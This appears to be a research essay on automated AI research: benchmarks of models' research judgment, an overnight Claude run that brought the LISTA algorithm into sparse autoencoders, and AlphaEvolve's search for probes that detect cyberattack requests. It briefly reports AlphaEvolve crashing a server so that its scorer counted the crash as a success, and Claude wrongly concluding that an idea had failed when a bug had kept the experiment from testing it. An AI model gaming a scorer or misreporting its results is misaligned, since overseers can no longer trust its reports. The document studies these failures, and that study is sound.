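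The labels are also the experts' opinions rather than outcomes. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the forum post for *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered view. In Si and colleagues' follow-up, expert ratings of ideas alone were poor predictors of the results of carrying them out. A model that disagreed with the labels might therefore occasionally be right. But scores near 50% are hard to explain that way, because a model with better judgment than the experts should still agree with them on most of the clearest cases.

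### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a different kind of judgment, deciding what to try next on a problem someone else has set. Its eight new machine-learning tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one processor.

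Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, worked through the same coding agent without AI help. Models were compared with the best expert attempt on each task. If that expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

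Opus 5.5 still benefited from clear feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks harder by hiding how they would score the result, and tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, on them. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts, who had seen their scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, but a drop is what one would expect. The people who made the strongest attempts also began by measuring how much a result varied between runs, so that they could later ignore improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment.

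Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many adjusted a known recipe, others combined published components, and a few changed a component. None of these, and none of the human submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the human submissions, 72% combined published components.

These labels cannot be used to count ideas that borrow methods from other fields. Applying sparse coding to a network's activations, for example, would be a combination of published components, or a modification if the proposal added a trained encoder, so it would never reach the top category. Jaffe and Sherburn remark, more relevantly, that the strongest submissions did not use methods from other domains in non-obvious ways. That may reflect the tasks as much as the models, since nothing suggests that a method from a distant field would have been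 the quickest way to a high score.

### What a benchmark does for a model

These results are compatible because they measure different parts of research ability. The automated researchers did not have to know in advance which idea was good, because they could try a range of plausible methods and read the scores. If one method in fifty works, 150 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one that works, and the benchmark will identify it. The agents' attempts were far from independent, so the real figure would be lower. TasteVal rewards better choices, because each experiment uses up part of the budget, but a bad choice wastes only some computing time and the model can correct it after seeing the next score. In TASTE and in Si and colleagues' first study, the models receive no scores.

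This handicap compounds over repeated comparisons. An exhaustive search of other fields for a method to borrow might leave about a dozen candidates, of which one fits. Suppose there are 16, and a judge compares them in a knockout, picking the better of any two 60% of the time. The one that fits must win four rounds, so its chance of winning the knockout is $0.6^4$, or 13%, compared with 6% if the judge tossed a coin. If the judge were right 77% of the time, as the researchers were, the chance would be 35%. A reliable test, run on all 16 candidates, would identify the one that fits without a judge.

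The 60% figure may understate how well models judge structural fit. Whether a method's conditions hold is a narrower question than which project is worth several months of work, and a model that judges importance badly could still notice that principal component analysis doesn't suit a layer in superposition. Nobody seems to have measured that ability separately.

### On which side an interpretability method falls

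Interpretability methods can be partly benchmarked, using artificial data with known features. Sharkey and colleagues' 2022 test of this kind would have suited an automated researcher very well. Within a day, an agent could have run principal component analysis, clustering and a sparse autoencoder and kept the one that recovered the most feature directions. It would not have needed to understand why sparse coding fits the problem or know that neuroscientists used it.

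For a real language model, there is no such list of features to recover. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual proxy scores, so an agent could raise those scores without learning more about the network. Agents have already been set to work on improving SAEs, as the next section describes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against a similar risk with a hidden benchmark and simulated conversations. The nearest equivalents for interpretability are hidden artificial data, a comparison with a random network, and tests of whether the method can predict the effects of editing the network. It would still take judgment to decide whether the resulting features explain what the network is doing.

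Designing the benchmark also takes judgment. Sharkey and colleagues could build theirs because they already suspected that networks store more features than neurons and use only a few at a time. An agent given such data is also given the conditions for sparse coding, much as it would be by the more revealing wording of the problem statement. In 2020, researchers were starting from neurons that responded to cat faces and car fronts, and somebody had to decide what a solution should recover before anyone could score an agent on finding it.

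## Agents that borrowed methods while improving interpretability tools

By early 2026, SAE researchers had a benchmark built from artificial activations with known features. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it overnight. Claude found a 2010 paper on sparse coding and turned its algorithm, LISTA, into an SAE encoder. Chanin, an SAE researcher, had never heard of LISTA.

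### The overnight run

The benchmark comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features can occur only when a broader feature is present, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features. The two relevant scores are an F1 score for whether latents switch on when the right features are present, and the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions. The best existing design was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of latents so that the smallest group already gives a rough reconstruction. It scored 0.88 on F1 and 0.78 on cosine similarity. A classifier trained on the correct labels had an F1 score of 0.97.

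Claude repeatedly thought of a change, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one processor and wrote a report. Chanin steered it by editing a list of ideas in the instruction file. F1 had reached 0.95 by morning, and with occasional input from Chanin it reached 0.97 within another day. The cosine similarity rose to 0.84, close to Chanin's estimated maximum of about 0.87 for an SAE of this width.

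| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start with more active latents and reduce the number during training | A setting in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Block most of the training signals between Matryoshka groups | A setting in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| LISTA encoder | Claude, from the 2010 paper |
| Give more weight to badly reconstructed examples | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
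| Sort latents by how often they are active | Chanin |

Chanin credits LISTA with a few percentage points of the nine-point gain in F1, but doesn't report a separate figure for each change.

### How LISTA works

LISTA is a faster version of ISTA, an algorithm that finds a sparse code by correcting an estimate repeatedly. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector, $D$ a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and $\mathbf{c}$ the current estimate of the feature strengths. If strengths cannot be negative, each correction is

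$$\mathbf{c}^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{c}^{(t)}+\eta D^{T}\big(\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{c}^{(t)}\big)-\eta\lambda\right).$$

The inner bracket is the part of the activation that the estimate has not yet explained. Multiplying it by $D^T$ measures how far it points along each feature. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the correction, and $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty.

When $\mathbf{c}$ starts at $0$, the first step gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^T\mathbf{x}-\eta\lambda)$, which has the same form as an ordinary SAE encoder. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) writes out this step and the next. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also explains the SAE as a special case of LISTA.

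In the earlier example with three arrows in a plane, further steps recover the feature that the SAE missed. The true strengths were (3, 1, 0), but the SAE's single step gave (2.5, 0, 0). That estimate leaves (0, 0.87) of the activation vector unexplained, and the dot product of this remainder with the second arrow is 0.75. With $\eta=0.3$ and a negligible penalty, one correction gives (2.5, 0.225, 0), and twenty give about (2.97, 0.97, 0).

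In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun shortened this process by replacing the fixed matrices with learned ones:

$$\mathbf{c}^{(t+1)}=S_{\theta_t}\!\left(W_t\,\mathbf{c}^{(t)}+B_t\,\mathbf{x}\right),$$

where $S$ shrinks every value towards zero and removes the small ones. According to Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 10 to 20 learned steps do as well as more than 100 steps of FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA.

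Claude's version is simpler. It makes a single correction with a weight of 0.3 and uses the SAE's own encoder matrix $M$ for both steps. Leaving out the constant offsets, it computes scores $\mathbf{h}=M\mathbf{x}$, keeps the highest ones as $\mathbf{c}$, and then selects again from

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+0.3\,M(\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{c}).$$

Suppose three of a layer's features are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The input contains A at strength 2 and B at strength 1, and the SAE keeps two latents. Let $M=D^T$.

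| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First score | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Kept at first | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Product with the remainder | −0.72 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Corrected score | 1.78 | 1.30 | 0.84 |
| Kept in the end | 1.78 | 1.30 | 0 |

At first, C ranks above B only because C overlaps with A. The correction lowers C because A already accounts for the overlapping part of the activation, and B replaces it. The right features are now active, though their strengths are still slightly wrong.

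### Why it fits, and where the fit is incomplete

LISTA needs a signal that is a sum of a few elements from a known dictionary, which the SAE's decoder supplies. The method is useful when the elements overlap, as they must when features outnumber neurons. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that in this case a one-step encoder cannot recover all sparse codes with two or more active features, even where a better algorithm could. LISTA therefore addresses a weakness of the SAE's one-step encoder.

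Gregor and LeCun's network learned to imitate ISTA with a fixed dictionary, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together. Chanin was surprised that the method worked at all in this setting. A more flexible encoder can also reconstruct activations by exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen this in SAEs based on matching pursuit, another step-by-step method. Those SAEs reconstructed activations better without learning the true features. Claude's encoder behaved similarly with more than three corrections or with a learned weight.

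Extra corrections may have done badly for a simpler reason. In the code Chanin printed, each round subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous remainder instead of from the original activation. This makes no difference with one correction, but in the example above, a second would lower A's score by 0.75 instead of raising it by about 0.06. If the code Claude ran did the same, the experiments with several corrections were not a fair test of LISTA.

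### On real language models

Chanin has not shown that the improvement carries over to real language models. At a weight of 0.3, the LISTA encoder seemed to break on these models, and at lower weights Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. Some quality measures rose while others fell, and testing one change properly could cost over $1,000 in compute.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined those measures. It found two of them unreliable, the same two that Chanin had said gave conflicting results. Scores on one got worse the longer an SAE trained. The other ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features of artificial data, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Even the best measure distinguished poorly between variants of one design. The early tests on language models are therefore weak evidence either for or against LISTA.

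A better encoder alone may not help much. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, the results did not consistently improve, so they identify the dictionary as the bottleneck. Claude's encoder might still help, because it affects what the dictionary learns during training.

The closest follow-up is Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Chanin and Bruno Olshausen are among the authors. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and corrects its estimate ten times for each input. It also has a new rule for learning the dictionary, intended to stop rare features from learning more slowly than common ones. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B against SAEs trained on the same amount of text, and against another repeated-correction method that learned its dictionary in the usual way.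 These are the results with about 524,000 latents:

| Measure | BeFOND | Best one-step SAE | Repeated correction, usual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.751 |
| Changing one attribute and preserving others | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.685 |

Both measures were among the steadier ones in Chanin's audit, and BeFOND's lead is well above the variation between repeated evaluations. The last column shows that repeated correction is not enough by itself. Vafaii and colleagues did not include Claude's encoder in the comparison, so their result supports correcting the first estimate in general but not the version Claude built.

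### How much of the idea was Claude's

Chanin had told Claude to spend time looking at related fields, and Claude could search the web, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers can search the literature. Nobody named LISTA or suggested correcting the encoder's output, so Claude showed more initiative than it would have by choosing from a list of methods. But LISTA comes from a field closely related to SAEs. SAEs descend from sparse coding, and the title of Gregor and LeCun's LISTA paper includes that term, so an ordinary search could have found it. Chanin thinks the idea would be obvious to an expert in both SAEs and classical dictionary learning.

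Researchers had already used parts of the idea. Yun and colleagues used iterative sparse coding to compute their codes for BERT in 2021. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* built ISTA steps into language models in 2024. The same year, O'Neill and colleagues compared SAE encoders with iterative sparse coding and with a method that keeps an SAE's dictionary but searches for the best code for each input. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), an interpretability paper, cites Gregor and LeCun. *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (2025) comes closest to the idea. It describes a LISTA encoder that keeps only the largest values at each step, though not for interpreting a language model.

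Claude may not have read any of these, and its combination of one correction with a Matryoshka SAE may well be new. But they show a problem with case reports. The person who reports that an agent's idea is new is usually the person it surprised, and that surprise depends partly on what they have read. In the comments on Chanin's post, a researcher who had worked on the Gemini probes described below wrote that such algorithms were "in the water supply in 2024" and that their team had even used FISTA. Chanin replied that this older work deserved another look, and that it was strange that nothing from classical dictionary learning had outperformed SAEs. The commenter thought that researchers had turned to other kinds of dictionary.

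The same commenter suspected that many gains from automated research are noise, because an agent can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever scores best. If fifty useless changes each moved the score at random with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best would look more than a point better. A nine-point gain is probably too large to be noise of this kind, but the gain from a minor change, such as the new weighting of examples, could be pure luck. Chanin agreed that the experiment probably contained a lot of this noise, but considered the approach worthwhile even if only a tenth of the results were real insights. Chanin also suspected that Claude had tuned its design too closely to this one artificial dataset, and planned to test it on others with different properties.

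Claude's judgment was a poor safeguard. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea had failed. It also tended to keep building on its first successes unless Chanin pushed it to try something different.

Another commenter had given the same benchmark to a group of Claude agents two weeks earlier and reached an F1 score of 0.989 with a different refinement. For each active latent, their method calculates whether removing it would make the reconstruction worse. With residual $\mathbf{r}$, feature direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ and strength $c_i$, the score is

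$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f}_i+c_i\|\mathbf{f}_i\|^2,$$

and the method switches off latents that score too low. In the example above, C scores −1.2 + 1.2 = 0 after the first step, so it would go, although this method would not switch B on. It removed about a third of the active latents and needed no retraining. Statisticians have long pruned variables from regression models in much the same way. The commenter had not tested it on a real language model either.

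Both runs improved the encoder's first guess, which suggests that agents can reliably find this weakness when they have a clear score. LISTA was not the only way to fix it, so a high score alone doesn't show that Claude chose the most apt method.

### AlphaEvolve and other searches

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied a more systematic search to probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard attention probe takes a weighted average over the prompt, so it can miss a short harmful request in a very long text. The researchers' own fix, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring word or word fragment instead.

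They gave the attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the ones that score well. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe. In both designs they selected for further study, it had arrived at something like MultiMax.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Weighted test error |
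|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 7.8% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Best probe designed by the researchers and trained only on short prompts | 1.7% | 2.50% |

The difference in overall error between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. This case comes close to an accidental retrodiction test, because people had already found an answer but not yet published it. But taking a maximum over a text is a well-established technique in text classification that would have been in the language model's training data, and 2,500 scored attempts allow a lot of trial and error.

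Kramár and colleagues believe that much of an early improvement came from lucky random starting values, and they reduced this noise by training each design several times. In a related search for prompts that evade safeguards, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced text so long that it crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the crash as a success. Late in the probe search, the programs also acquired comments that used another field's vocabulary, such as "Holographic Attention", without its method. These comments probably appeared because one of the prompts had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

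In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex designed statistical models for tables of data, with the aim that a language model could predict each one's behaviour from its printed description. One design was nearly as accurate as the most accurate existing model and passed 71% of the readability tests, compared with 17% for that model. The objection about noise is weaker for these results, because they come partly from tests and datasets that the agents had not worked on. However, the agents mostly combined algorithms from their own field rather than borrowing from a distant one. LISTA, which came from a neighbouring field, remains the clearest example of an agent bringing an outside method into work on a network's activations.

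### Case reports and retrodiction tests

In the LISTA case, nobody knew the answer in advance, so nobody could have written the problem statement to hint at it. Claude was also a current model using all of its knowledge, whereas models with an early training cutoff are weak. Claude then had to adapt the method, including deciding to stop after one correction. A test that ends with a written proposal would not have examined that work.

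But a case report doesn't give a success rate. People seldom write up the nights when an agent found nothing, and Chanin deliberately left out the ideas that failed. A case report also doesn't show how often the same agent would recommend LISTA where LISTA is no use, or whether the agent relied on a memory of earlier work. A retrodiction test can measure both rates directly and, with a sound cutoff, limit the reliance on memory.

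The LISTA case could be used for such a test. An experimenter could describe the weakness of one-step encoders to a model without web access, in many fresh conversations, and count how often it proposes repeated correction. The experimenter could also pose a matching problem that the method doesn't suit, in which the features are at right angles to one another. The first set of scores would then already be correct, so a model that understood the method should respond that no correction is needed.
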